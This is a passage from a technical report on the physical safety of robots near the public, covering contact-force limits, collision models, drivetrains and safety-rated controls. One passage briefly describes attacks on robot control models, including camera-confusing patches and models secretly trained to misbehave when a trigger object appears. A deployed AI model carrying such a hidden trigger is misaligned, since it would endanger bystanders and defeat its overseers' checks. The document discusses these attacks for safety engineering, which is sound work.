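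Pain limits are justified by the margin between the force that hurts and the force that injures, and this margin is smallest for frail people. A woman of 85 with brittle bones and thin skin may feel pain at the same 15 N as a student, yet be injured by a force that only hurts the student. Age barely affected the pain thresholds measured in Mainz, but the oldest subject was 66, and people who feel pain at the same force are not necessarily injured at the same force.

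Children's small size is a problem as well as their fragility. The specification allows a brief blow of 280 N to the chest, which is almost twice the weight of a 15 kg child, who also has a smaller ribcage to absorb it.

Attempts to write broader limits have not solved the problem. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), an early draft of such limits, covered any machine designed to work among people without barriers, and included falls that a machine causes. The later draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), covered only adults and left out sharp edges, falls and all contact above the shoulders. ISO has sent it back to the committee.

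### Crash tests with a child dummy

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about children. In its tests at a Swiss car-crash facility, a wheeled robot hit two dummies with a flat nylon plate on its front. One dummy represented a child of three to five (1.05 m, 15 kg) and the other an average American man (81.5 kg). The robot weighed 60 kg, about as much as a commercial delivery or cleaning robot, or 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

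The highest speed, 3.1 m/s, is the speed at which the robot and the bystander approach each other. It can occur in a shop when a child runs at 1.5 m/s towards a robot travelling at 1.6 m/s.

| Part struck | Robot | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head | 133 kg | HIC 10 | HIC 44 | HIC 549; 14% risk of serious injury |
| Child's chest | 133 kg | No significant risk of serious injury | No significant risk of serious injury | 51% risk of serious injury |
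| Child's chest | 60 kg | No significant risk of serious injury | No significant risk of serious injury | 32% risk of serious injury |
| Man's shin | 133 kg | 8% risk of fracture | 15% risk of fracture | 33% risk of fracture |

At the highest speed, the force on the child's chest peaked at about 1,260 N, four and a half times the adult limit for a brief blow. The researchers conclude that keeping the relative speed below 1.5 m/s, or covering the robot in shock-absorbing material, can bring the risk under 5%, the level that car-safety assessors accept.

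That conclusion applies only to serious injuries from the first blow. Even at 1.0 m/s, the man had an 8% risk of a broken shin, which counts as a moderate injury. Falls were worse and were dangerous at every speed. In seven of the 14 trials with the child dummy, its head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The same happened in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. A dummy cannot put out its hands or take a step, so these results overstate the danger to a healthy adult, but they are probably more accurate for someone who uses a walking frame.

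The simulations also covered head impacts at other weights and speeds. For children of 3 to 12, the risk of a skull fracture reached 5% at 1.41 m/s. For those under 18 kg, the model predicted concussion at only 0.15 m/s. The concussion result is hard to believe, because small children walk into tables at several times that speed and are usually fine. The model may overestimate the risk from gentle bumps, but there are no measurements on real children to correct it.

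The other results have gaps too. The researchers scaled adult risk curves down to the child's size because data on injured children are scarce. They could not assess damage to internal organs, and they had no female or elderly dummy. They cite evidence that people over 70 are 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to fracture a shin, which would raise the 15% risk at 1.5 m/s to between 25% and 28%.

Later work has added little about either group. Behrens and Zimmermann's volunteers were all of working age. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that acceptable limits depend on the user and the setting, and that a robot near a premature baby's head would need evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. They ask makers to state which users a safety claim covers. At present, a claim for a robot in a shop can cover only healthy adults.

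### What limit a public place would need

A contact limit for robots near the public has to be safe for the most sensitive body part of anyone the robot could hit. Zanella and colleagues recommend the face limit for any robot that cannot tell which part of the body it is about to touch. Around children, this limit would apply to almost every moving part, from the wheels to the shoulders. Contact would be limited to 65 N and 110 N/cm², and these values would not be doubled for brief impacts.

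Even this is too high, because most healthy adults feel pain at that pressure. If the standard-setters had protected all but the most sensitive tenth of the Mainz subjects, the pressure limit at the jaw would be 34 N/cm² instead of 110. The 2025 ISO draft gives similar values for contact that should stay painless however often it happens. They are 28 N/cm² and 22 N for a lasting push, and 56 N/cm² and 44 N for a brief one. Although the draft excludes children and heads, its values are a better provisional limit for a shop than those in the table. It is unknown whether they are low enough for a toddler's face.

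Head impacts need a limit on acceleration as well. Paez-Granados and Billard propose an HIC below 500 and a peak acceleration below 62 g, similar to the rules for playground surfaces. But an HIC of 500 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury per impact. That risk may be tolerable for car crashes, which most people rarely experience, but if a fleet of robots hit 100 children on the head in a year at that level, about five would be seriously injured. The child dummy's HIC of 44 at 1.5 m/s shows that a much stricter limit is feasible.

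None of these limits prevents a robot from pushing someone over. A 15 kg child whose heels are 7 cm behind her centre of gravity will tip backwards under a steady push of about 16 N at chest height, unless she takes a step. This force is below the strictest force limit in the ISO draft. A robot that moves among small children therefore has to stop pushing almost as soon as it touches one, or be too weak to push a child at all. Sharp edges and gaps that could trap a head or a finger need their own rules, because no single force limit makes them safe.

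Limits this strict would make many existing robots very slow. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm, with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, may strike a face at no more than 0.15 m/s under the 65 N limit. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so 44 N would allow about 0.10 m/s. At that speed the arm would take ten seconds to cross a one-metre aisle. A robot that has to work faster near children needs a lighter or softer arm.

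## How mass, speed and posture set the force of a blow

A lighter arm hits with less force, but how much less depends on which part of the body it hits. To establish premise 2, that every powered contact stays below the contact limits, an engineer needs a formula that calculates force from the robot's mass and speed. ISO/TS 15066 gives a simple one, which treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents the person's flesh.

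### From speed to force

Suppose a robot hand moves at speed v towards a head that is at rest and free to recoil. The hand has an effective mass m_R, which is the mass a struck person feels at the point of contact, and the head has a mass m_H. On contact, the hand slows down and the head speeds up until they move together. At that moment the tissue between them is at its most compressed. By conservation of momentum, their shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The pair now has less kinetic energy than the hand brought with it, and the difference has gone into the tissue:

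E = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Engineers call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k, so equating the two energies gives the peak force:

F = v √(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's constants for the skull and forehead as a mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150 N/mm. If a robot hand with an effective mass of 2 kg strikes the head, the reduced mass of the hand and head is about 1.4 kg. At 1 m/s the hand carries 1 joule, of which 0.69 joules go into the tissue. The force peaks at about 450 N after roughly 5 milliseconds, when the tissue is compressed by 3 mm. Because force is proportional to speed, the skull's limit of 130 N restricts the hand to about 0.3 m/s.

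For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The same hand at the same speed produces about 220 N, so the limit of 280 N for a brief blow allows about 1.3 m/s, more than four times the speed allowed for the head. About half of the difference, in proportional terms, comes from the softness of the chest, which compresses by almost 9 mm and so lowers the peak force for the same energy. The rest comes from the force limit, which is about twice the skull's.

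The table repeats the calculation for other robots.

| Effective mass of the robot | Force on the head at 1 m/s | Speed allowed for the head | Force on the chest at 1 m/s | Speed allowed for the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 350 N | 0.37 m/s | 156 N | 1.79 m/s |
| 2 kg | 454 N | 0.29 m/s | 218 N | 1.28 m/s |
| 5 kg | 592 N | 0.22 m/s | 333 N | 0.84 m/s |
| 20 kg | 736 N | 0.18 m/s | 577 N | 0.49 m/s |
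| 60 kg | 784 N | 0.17 m/s | 775 N | 0.36 m/s |

The force on the head levels off because a free head moves out of the way of a heavy robot. In this model, the force at 1 m/s cannot exceed about 810 N, however heavy the robot is. Zanella and colleagues note that in this regime the robot's kinetic energy can be much larger than the energy the tissue can absorb. A 60 kg robot at 1 m/s carries 30 joules, of which only about 2 go into the head's tissue. Halving the robot's mass to 30 kg would lower the force by just 3%. To soften a blow to the head, a designer has to slow the striking part or make it lighter than the head.

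### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two masses do not bounce apart. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a lecture course at the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes the assumption that all the lost energy goes into the struck body part as the worst case. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", partly because most real contacts are between elastic and inelastic. For peak force, however, assuming an inelastic collision provides less margin than it seems to. The masses bounce apart after the tissue has reached its greatest compression, so the bounce reduces the energy that stays in the tissue but not the peak force.

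Other simplifications can make the model underestimate the force. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that the model uses a single spring constant for each body part, whereas real tissue stiffens as it compresses. The model also assumes that the robot is coasting. If a motor keeps pushing the 2 kg hand with 100 N during the impact, the peak force on the head rises from about 450 N to 530 N.

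The constants describe adults, and substituting a toddler's smaller head makes the toddler seem slightly safer than an adult if an engineer looks only at force. If the toddler's head weighs 3 kg and is as stiff as an adult's, the force falls by about 7%, but the head's acceleration rises by more than a third.

A robot that brakes when it senses contact can do little to reduce the first peak in force. Stopping a 2 kg hand moving at 1 m/s within 5 milliseconds takes an average braking force of 400 N, and a robot with motors that strong could also push with 400 N.

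### The mass a struck person feels

The robot's effective mass is the weak point of the calculation. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the specification's rule of thumb, which is the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This estimate is the same for every posture and direction of impact. Hoffmann presents measurements of downward blows by two industrial arms at different points in their workspace. Some of the forces differed by 100%, although the specification predicted the same force.

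Oussama Khatib, a roboticist, worked out a more accurate definition. Let q be the robot's posture and n the direction of the blow. The effective mass m then follows from

1/m = nᵀ J(q) M(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ n.

The inertia matrix M(q) gives the torque each joint needs to produce a given set of joint accelerations. It depends on posture because a stretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The Jacobian J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that touches the person. Its transpose, J(q)ᵀ, converts a force at that point into joint torques.

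The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. If the person pushes back on the robot with 1 N along n, the transposed Jacobian converts that push into joint torques, the inverse of the inertia matrix converts the torques into joint accelerations, and the Jacobian converts those into an acceleration of the contact point. The final nᵀ keeps only the part along n. If that part is 0.5 m/s², the robot's effective mass along n is 2 kg.

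### Bent arms and stretched arms

Hoffmann illustrates the effect with a textbook arm simple enough to work out by hand. It has frictionless joints and two weightless rods, each one metre long, with a 1 kg mass at the elbow and another at the hand.

A push across the forearm moves only the mass at the hand, because the forearm pivots at the elbow, so the person feels an effective mass of 1 kg at any elbow angle. A push along the forearm must also move the elbow, which can travel only in a circle around the shoulder. When the elbow is bent by an angle θ from straight, the effective mass along the forearm is 1 + 1/sin²θ kilograms. This is 2 kg when the elbow is at a right angle and 34 kg when it is ten degrees from straight. When the arm is straight, the push passes along both rods into the shoulder's mounting, and the effective mass is infinite.

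The next table combines these masses with the head from the first example. The last two columns assume that the shoulder turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second and that the elbow keeps its angle until the blow.

| Direction of the blow | Bend at the elbow | Effective mass | Force on the head at 1 m/s | Hand speed in that direction | Force at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the forearm | 90° | 2 kg | 454 N | 1.0 m/s | 454 N |
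| Along the forearm | 30° | 5 kg | 592 N | 0.5 m/s | 296 N |
| Along the forearm | 10° | 34 kg | 765 N | 0.17 m/s | 133 N |
| Across the forearm | 90° | 1 kg | 350 N | 1.0 m/s | 350 N |
| Across the forearm | 0° (straight) | 1 kg | 350 N | 2.0 m/s | 699 N |

A nearly straight arm has a high effective mass along its length, but its joints can barely move the hand in that direction, so it cannot punch hard. A sideways sweep is much more dangerous because the hand, two metres from the shoulder, moves twice as fast. An engineer who looked only for the posture with the highest effective mass would miss this blow. For premise 2, the worst case is the posture and direction with the highest v√μ for each body part the robot can reach.

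The ranking changes when the speed comes from something other than the robot's joints. If a person walks into the outstretched hand at 1 m/s, the 1 m/s column applies, and the nearly straight arm becomes the worst of the five.

For this arm, the specification's rule of thumb gives 1 kg, the lowest value in the table. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework* criticises the rule because it often overestimates the effective mass by a wide margin. Overestimates are likely for real arms because much of their weight is near the shoulder, where it hardly moves. But the rule can also give too low a value for some directions, so it does not provide the upper bound that a safety case needs.

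### Arms on moving and balancing bodies

A shop robot's arm is mounted on a base that can roll, turn and tilt, so the engineer includes these movements in the Jacobian and the inertia matrix. The base's speed adds to the arm's. A hand that reaches forward at 1 m/s from a base rolling forward at 1 m/s arrives at 2 m/s, which doubles the force compared with a stationary base.

A base that can roll back also lowers the effective mass, because the robot can recoil when something pushes along its straight arm. If the robot is not braced against anything, the person feels at most its total mass. For a 60 kg robot hitting a head that is free to move, this barely lowers the force, from about 810 N to 784 N at 1 m/s. Bending the elbow helps much more, if the joint yields when something pushes the hand. Many joints do not yield easily, because their gears make the motor's spinning parts feel much heavier.

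The rule of thumb makes little sense for a humanoid, since every part of it moves. The rule would give a 60 kg humanoid an effective mass of 30 kg whether its fingertip or its chest hit the person. Researchers have begun to develop better models. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites an impact model for "floating-base tree-like robots", meaning robots with several limbs and no fixed mounting. Such a model can predict the first blow, but the robot may then step forward or throw out an arm to stay upright, and either movement can cause another contact. The engineer has to include these movements in the search for the worst case.

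### Clamping

In a clamping contact, the steady force after the first blow is

F = τ / r,

where τ is the joint's torque and r, the lever arm, is the distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the robot pushes. Suppose a shoulder motor delivers 60 newton-metres. It presses with 100 N at a hand 0.6 metres away and with 300 N at a point on the upper arm 0.2 metres away. A finger in a gap 5 cm from the axis would receive 1,200 N. With a clamping limit of 140 N for the hand, this arm is safe only at points more than 43 cm from the shoulder's axis.

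A slower arm gives the person more time to pull free, but it presses just as hard on a trapped finger because speed does not appear in the formula. The engineer has to limit the torque or design the robot so that nothing fits into the gap.

Posture also affects how hard the arm can push, in the opposite way to its effect on speed. When the two-rod arm pushes along its forearm, the shoulder's lever arm is sin θ metres. The same 60 newton-metres of torque produces 60 N with the elbow bent 90 degrees, 120 N at 30 degrees and about 350 N at 10 degrees. The nearly straight arm can therefore crush someone against a wall, by the same principle as a nutcracker, even though it could not punch hard.

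Even these figures may understate the initial force. If the motor applies its full torque suddenly, the arm overshoots, and the force on a springy body part can briefly reach twice τ / r. Damping in the flesh reduces this peak, but the engineer would have to measure by how much.

The base can also clamp someone. A wheeled robot with strong enough motors can push until its tyres slip. For a 60 kg robot and a friction coefficient of 0.6, that happens at about 350 N, two and a half times the clamping limit for an adult's chest. A slippery floor would lower the force, but it isn't a practical safeguard in a shop.

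Low speed lessens the initial blow to a trapped body part. Because the part cannot recoil, the reduced mass becomes the robot's whole effective mass, so the robot's mass matters much more than it does when the part is free. At 1 m/s, the 2 kg hand hits a head against a wall with about 550 N, compared with 450 N for a free head. A 60 kg robot hits it with 3,000 N, compared with 784 N.

In the specification's model, the body part can always recoil, so engineers have to decide for themselves how to apply the model to clamping. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about the specification of that name, sets out four ways to assess a blow that pins a body part only briefly. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* gives permitted speeds for an arm descending towards a hand on a table. An arm made by Universal Robots may move at up to 0.13 m/s if it could clamp the hand and 0.26 m/s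 if it could not. For a lighter KUKA arm, the limits are 0.16 and 0.32 m/s.

A quick reaction is more useful against clamping than against the first peak in force. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a controller that checks for contact a thousand times a second. One of its responses freezes the arm, which could leave a trapped finger under pressure. Another makes the motors support only the arm's weight, so that they stop squeezing and the person can push the arm away. But the controller is software, with thresholds that users can edit for each application, so it does not count as a physical limit.

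### The Figure 02 lawsuit

The American company Figure AI builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company fired him for warning executives about its robots.

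Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel says that in his July 2025 impact tests the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that these forces were more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. Robotics & Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch and credits the website Futurism, but the Futurism article, Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, also gives a quarter of an inch.

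Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, the company gave him a raise the day after the impact tests. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, says he lost his job on 2 September because of what the company called a "change in direction".

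The case may never establish how hard the robot can hit. DDG explains that one of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. The main dispute is about why the company fired him, so he could win or lose whether or not his measurements were right. Repeating the tests would also be difficult, since Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots in September 2026.

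The alleged ratio is hard to interpret without the pain threshold that Gruendel used. If it was the specification's 130 N for the skull, the force was 2,600 N. In the collision model, a 2 kg hand would have to hit a free head at 5.7 m/s to produce that force, and even an extremely heavy arm would have to move at 3.2 m/s. These speeds are rough because the specification's constants are meant for contact near the pain threshold, not for blows that break bones. The same blow would also produce a higher force on a rigidly mounted sensor than on a head that can recoil.

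If the 20-to-1 ratio of the robot's force to the pain threshold is right, small design changes would not bring the robot below that threshold. Force is proportional to speed but only to the square root of the reduced mass. Figure would have to make the arm 20 times slower, cut the reduced mass by a factor of 400, or combine smaller changes to speed, mass and padding.

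## Motors, gears and other parts that enforce the limits

An arm's speed, effective mass and torque depend on its drivetrain, the motor, gears and other parts that move a joint. To complete premise 2, an engineer has to work out the most force, speed or energy that these parts can deliver when the software commands full output from every joint at once.

### Torque, speed and travel

An electric motor's torque rises with the current through its windings until its iron saturates, after which extra current mostly produces heat. This maximum, the peak torque, is a physical limit, but it can be far higher than the torque the motor can sustain. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed research robot whose shoulder motors peak at 90 newton-metres, although the arm cannot hold more than 2 kg at full stretch for long without overheating. A safety case has to use the peak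 torque because a blow lasts only milliseconds.

The supply voltage limits a motor's speed. A spinning motor also acts as a generator, producing a voltage that opposes the supply and grows with speed. When the two voltages are nearly equal, the motor stops accelerating. An engineer who relies on this cap has to calculate it for a full battery, because a lithium-ion cell rated at 3.6 V reaches 4.2 V when charged, which raises the top speed by about 17%. Some motor controllers can exceed the cap by electrically weakening the motor's magnetic field.

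End stops limit an arm's energy as well as its posture. The most energy a joint can give the arm is its maximum torque multiplied by the angle it turns through, in radians. A torque of 10 newton-metres over half a turn gives 31 joules, and a stop that halves the swing also halves this maximum.

Lens, von Stryk and Karguth (2012), in *Safety Properties and Collision Behavior of Robotic Arms with Elastic Tendon Actuation*, simulated a worst-case fault that put the full 12 V supply on the motors of a light arm. The arm swung across its range, and its hand hit a surface as stiff as a human neck at 6.3 m/s. The supply voltage limited the hand's speed, but to a level far above the maximum of about 1 m/s that the collision model allows for a blow to the head, even with the hand's effective mass of only about 0.12 kg.

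### What gearing does to a blow

Most electric motors spin too fast and push too weakly to drive an arm directly, so designers put gears in between. With a gear ratio of N:1, the joint turns N times more slowly than the motor and receives N times its torque. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, turns N times as fast as the joint. If its inertia is J and the joint's speed is ω, the rotor's kinetic energy is

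½ J (Nω)² = ½ (N²J) ω².

Anyone who stops the arm also has to stop the motor's rotor. A rotor with inertia J behind an N:1 gear acts as an inertia of N²J at the joint, which adds N²J / r² to the arm's effective mass at a distance r from the joint. For example, a rotor of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gear acts as 1 kg m² at the joint and adds 4 kg at half a metre. Behind a 10:1 gear, the same rotor adds 0.04 kg at that distance.

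The table applies both gears to a simple arm whose own mass is equivalent to 1 kg at the hand, half a metre from the joint. The motor produces 1 newton-metre of torque and has a top speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute. The full-power blow assumes that the arm swings half a turn from rest before impact, without friction or gravity.

| | 10:1 gear | 100:1 gear |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass at the hand | 1.04 kg | 5 kg |
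| Force on the head at 1 m/s | 355 N | 592 N |
| Steady clamping force at the hand | 20 N | 200 N |
| Hand speed at full power | 7.8 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| Force on the head at full power | about 2,800 N | about 1,200 N |

At equal speed, the arm with the lower gear ratio hits more softly, and it cannot clamp hard. At full power, it hits more than twice as hard as the other arm because its drivetrain lets it move much faster. For example, AthenaZero has a low-inertia arm with a shoulder gear ratio of only 5:1, and it has thrown a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s.

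A physical speed cap low enough to protect people's heads is hard to build. The arm with the 10:1 gear would have to stay below 0.37 m/s, so its motor could turn no faster than about 70 revolutions per minute. A 1,000:1 gear would limit the robot's hand to 0.2 m/s, but the arm could then press with 2,000 N. A designer can therefore limit mass and clamping force through the robot's physical design, but will usually need a safety-rated speed limit as well.

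Measurements support the claim that higher gearing increases an arm's effective mass. Morgan and colleagues swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrists of AthenaZero and of a Franka Research 3, a commercial arm with gear ratios of at least 80:1. The effective mass was 0.83 kg for AthenaZero and 3.3 kg for the Franka, both close to the calculated values. The peak force was 124 N for AthenaZero and 208 N for the Franka. Both arms were holding still, so the test shows what a person would feel on walking into them but doesn't measure their top speed.

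The table makes low gears look better than they are, because with the same motor the 10:1 gear delivers only a tenth of the torque. A designer who needs the full torque has to use a larger motor with a heavier rotor. Morgan and colleagues note that in an idealised calculation, the effects of the lower gear ratio and the heavier rotor cancel for a given torque and motor mass. In practice, low gearing helps by avoiding the gears' own mass, inertia and friction.

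Makers' illustrations tend to leave this out. *Motor Physics* (2024), a tutorial by an engineer at the humanoid maker 1X, uses the example of a wheel that carries 3 joules. Splitting it into two wheels joined by a 10:1 gear raises the energy to 150 joules, and a 100:1 gear raises it to 15,000. The arithmetic is right, but the wheel on the motor side is 80 cm across, far larger than any robot's rotor. According to 1X's *A Gearless Future*, 80:1 gears can effectively add 24 kg to a humanoid's foot, compared with 0.5 kg for the company's own drives. Removing an 80:1 gear from the same motor would reduce the added mass 6,400-fold, not 48-fold, so 1X's motors presumably have much larger rotors.

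Software can also make a heavy joint feel lighter by measuring the torque and moving the motor out of the way. Morgan and colleagues estimate that this can reduce the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of about four to six. The reduction begins only after the robot has sensed the contact, which is too late to soften the first peak in force.

### Tendons, fuses, clutches and padding

A designer can also lighten an arm by moving its motors into the body or the upper arm and driving the joints with cables, called tendons. In the simulation by Lens and colleagues, this cut the energy of the blow from 24 joules to 2 and the peak force from 822 N to 334 N. Stretchy tendons lowered the force further, to 179 N.

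The same simulation tested fuses, which cut a motor's current when it gets too high. The fuses ended the clamping force but did not lower the first peak in force. With stretchy tendons, the fuse took 23 milliseconds to blow. A more sensitive fuse would have blown sooner, but it would also have blown during normal use.

A slip clutch lets a joint give way above a set torque. Ostyn, Vanderborght and Crevecoeur, in *Series Clutched Actuation for Collision Tolerant High-Speed Robots*, built a two-jointed arm with clutches made of spring-loaded plates, mainly to protect the gears. The clutches cut the torque on the drivetrain about tenfold, but a clutch in the elbow lowered the collision force at the tool by only 8%. The forearm's mass causes most of the first peak in that force, and the clutch cannot remove that part.

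A clutch protects against clamping only if it is set to slip at a low enough torque. The elbow clutch in that arm slips at 90 newton-metres, which is 240 N at the end of its 37.5 cm forearm, well above the 140 N clamping limit for an adult's hand. After slipping, it still transmits 30 newton-metres, or 80 N, so that the arm doesn't drop.

Padding lowers the stiffness in the collision formula. A pad of 50 N/mm in front of a skull of 150 N/mm gives a combined stiffness of 37.5 N/mm, which halves the peak force. For a 2 kg hand at 1 m/s, the peak falls from about 450 N to 230 N while the pad compresses by 4.5 mm. At 2 m/s the pad would have to compress by 9 mm, and a thinner one would bottom out and stop cushioning the impact. Padding spreads the clamping force on a trapped finger over a larger area but doesn't reduce it.

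### Springs that outrun their motors

In a series elastic drive, a spring sits between the gears and the arm. On impact the spring flexes, so the person does not have to stop the rotor all at once. Mehta and Losey (2025), in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, explain that the spring also makes the arm oscillate and move less precisely.

The safety benefit of elastic joints is disputed. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2010), in *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety*, found that elastic joints in full-scale robots reduce neither the head injury criterion nor the impact force compared with ordinary drives, which already flex somewhat. Lens and colleagues found that putting springs in joints that also carried the motors lowered the force from 822 N to 700 N. But the energy of the blow rose from 24 joules to 30,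 because the spring let the arm move faster than its motors.

A spring can move a robot's arm faster than the motor's speed limit allows. Suppose a motor can turn a joint at no more than one radian per second, so that a 1 kg hand half a metre from the joint moves at no more than 0.5 m/s. A latch holds the arm while the motor slowly winds a spring with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian through one radian, storing 50 joules. When the latch opens, the hand reaches 10 m/s in less than a tenth of a second, 20 times the speed the motor could give it.

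Pozo Fortunić, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Controlling the Timing of Energy Transfer in Elastic Joints*, built a single joint that works this way, with one clutch to hold the spring and another to connect it to the arm. An ordinary elastic joint can't lock its spring, but software can still build up speed by driving the joint back and forth at its natural frequency, much as a child pumps a playground swing.

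Premise 2 has to cover this command too, so an engineer must add the most energy the spring can store to the energy the motor supplies. The spring can store at most ½kφ², where k is its stiffness and φ is its greatest twist, and a mechanical stop enforces this limit by restricting the twist. Lens and colleagues acknowledge that a single swing at full voltage may not be the worst case for their elastic arm, so its 179 N can't be taken as an upper bound.

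### Three kinds of limit

An ordinary software setting, such as a maximum joint speed, is a number in the robot's main programs that engineers can change in seconds at no cost. Morgan and colleagues write that commercial arms sold for work beside people rely on programmed safeguards for safety, rather than on low inertia.

A safety-rated limit usually also relies on software, but the software runs on a separate safety controller. Typically, two channels measure the same speed and compare results, and either can stop the motor if they disagree. Physical limits, such as a rotor's inertia or a steel stop, need no electronics.

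Some limits are hard to classify as physical or as settings. AthenaZero's motors can take 130 A, but the motor drivers, the circuits that feed them, supply at most 70 A. This cap is physical if the drivers' components cannot carry more current. If they can, and a stored number limits the current, the cap is an ordinary setting, even though it is stored in a separate device.

### How often a safety-rated limit fails

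ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls in machinery, gives each safety function a performance level from a to e, based on its probability of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure means the function doesn't work when someone needs it. The last column of the table applies these levels to 10,000 robots that each run ten hours a day, or 36.5 million hours a year in total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per year in the fleet |
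|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 365 to 3,650 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 110 to 365 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 37 to 110 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 4 to 37 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.4 to 4 |

Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a dangerous command and a person within reach before someone notices the fault. But the rates cover only random hardware faults. A programming mistake in the safety controller would be present in all 10,000 robots. The standard addresses such mistakes through rules for writing and checking the software, but cannot quantify them.

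A performance level applies to a particular safety function, such as keeping the elbow below a certain speed, not to a whole robot. Synapticon's *Innovation Submission*, an award entry by a maker of motor electronics, claims level e for a humanoid safety system. That claim is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which functions the level covers. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a separate safety controller for up to 30 joints and says that no standard safety architecture for humanoids exists. One reason is that the usual response to a fault, cutting the motors' torque, can make a two-legged robot fall.

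### Bugs, attackers, wear and spare parts

The table tests each kind of limit against the software events in premise 4 and against three physical changes.

| Event | Ordinary software setting | Safety-rated limit | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | May fail | Holds if the bug is outside the safety controller | Holds |
| Model update | Holds only if the update leaves the setting alone | Holds | Holds |
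| Hacked robot | Fails if the attacker reaches the setting | Holds if nobody can change it over the network | Holds |
| Wear | Usually holds, but sensors drift | Self-checks catch many faults | May drift either way |
| Wrong spare part | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Owner's modification | Fails easily | Fails if the owner changes its settings or the arm's dimensions | Fails if the owner changes the part |

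The damage an attacker can do depends on which parts of the system they can change. Kojima and colleagues review attacks on the models that control robots, including printed patches that confuse the camera and models secretly trained to misbehave when an everyday object, such as a yellow CD, appears. These attacks corrupt only the model's commands, so even an ordinary speed setting in a separate program would still work. An attacker who can rewrite the robot's programs would remove that setting too, and could also pump energy into an elastic joint, which is another reason to include the spring in the bound.

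Wear makes some parts safer and others more dangerous. A motor loses torque as its magnets weaken, but a clutch may no longer slip if its plates corrode together, and foam can harden with age. Software cannot cause these changes, but it may not detect them, so the parts that enforce physical limits need inspections.

Wrong spare parts can defeat all three kinds of limit. If a mechanic replaced AthenaZero's drivers with ones that supply the full 130 A, the peak torque could rise by up to 86%. A safety controller that measures the motor's speed divides that by the gear ratio to get the joint's speed. If someone fits a 50:1 gearbox in place of a 100:1 one, the hand moves twice as fast as the controller calculates. A longer tool has a similar effect, because its tip moves faster than the hand.

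Physical limits therefore satisfy premise 4 as it stands, and safety-rated limits satisfy it if nobody can reconfigure them remotely. Someone with hand tools and access to the robot can defeat either kind of limit, so the safety case has to state which parts and attachments it covers.

### Fauna Sprout and 1X NEO

*Fauna Sprout* (2026) presents Sprout, a humanoid robot from Fauna Robotics for developers that is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg. It has soft outer panels, few gaps that could pinch, and motors that a person can push backwards. The company describes the robot's joint torque limits as conservative but does not publish them.

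The payload figures give a rough idea of Sprout's strength. With a bent elbow, each arm can in theory hold 11.2 kg for up to ten seconds, but only 1.1 kg indefinitely. Holding 11.2 kg takes about 110 N, which is below the 140 N clamping limit for an adult's chest but above the 65 N limit for the face. The arm's true maximum could be higher, since a payload rating normally leaves some torque in reserve.

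Several of Sprout's protections are software, including a setting that limits grip force to 12 N, below the 22 N that ISO's 2025 draft allowed for a lasting, painless push. The robot yields to pushes partly because its makers trained its control programs to do so, and they invite developers to replace those programs. Separate processors enforce some limits even when the main computer fails. *Fauna Sprout* gives no performance level for these processors, so a safety case could not yet count those limits as safety-rated.

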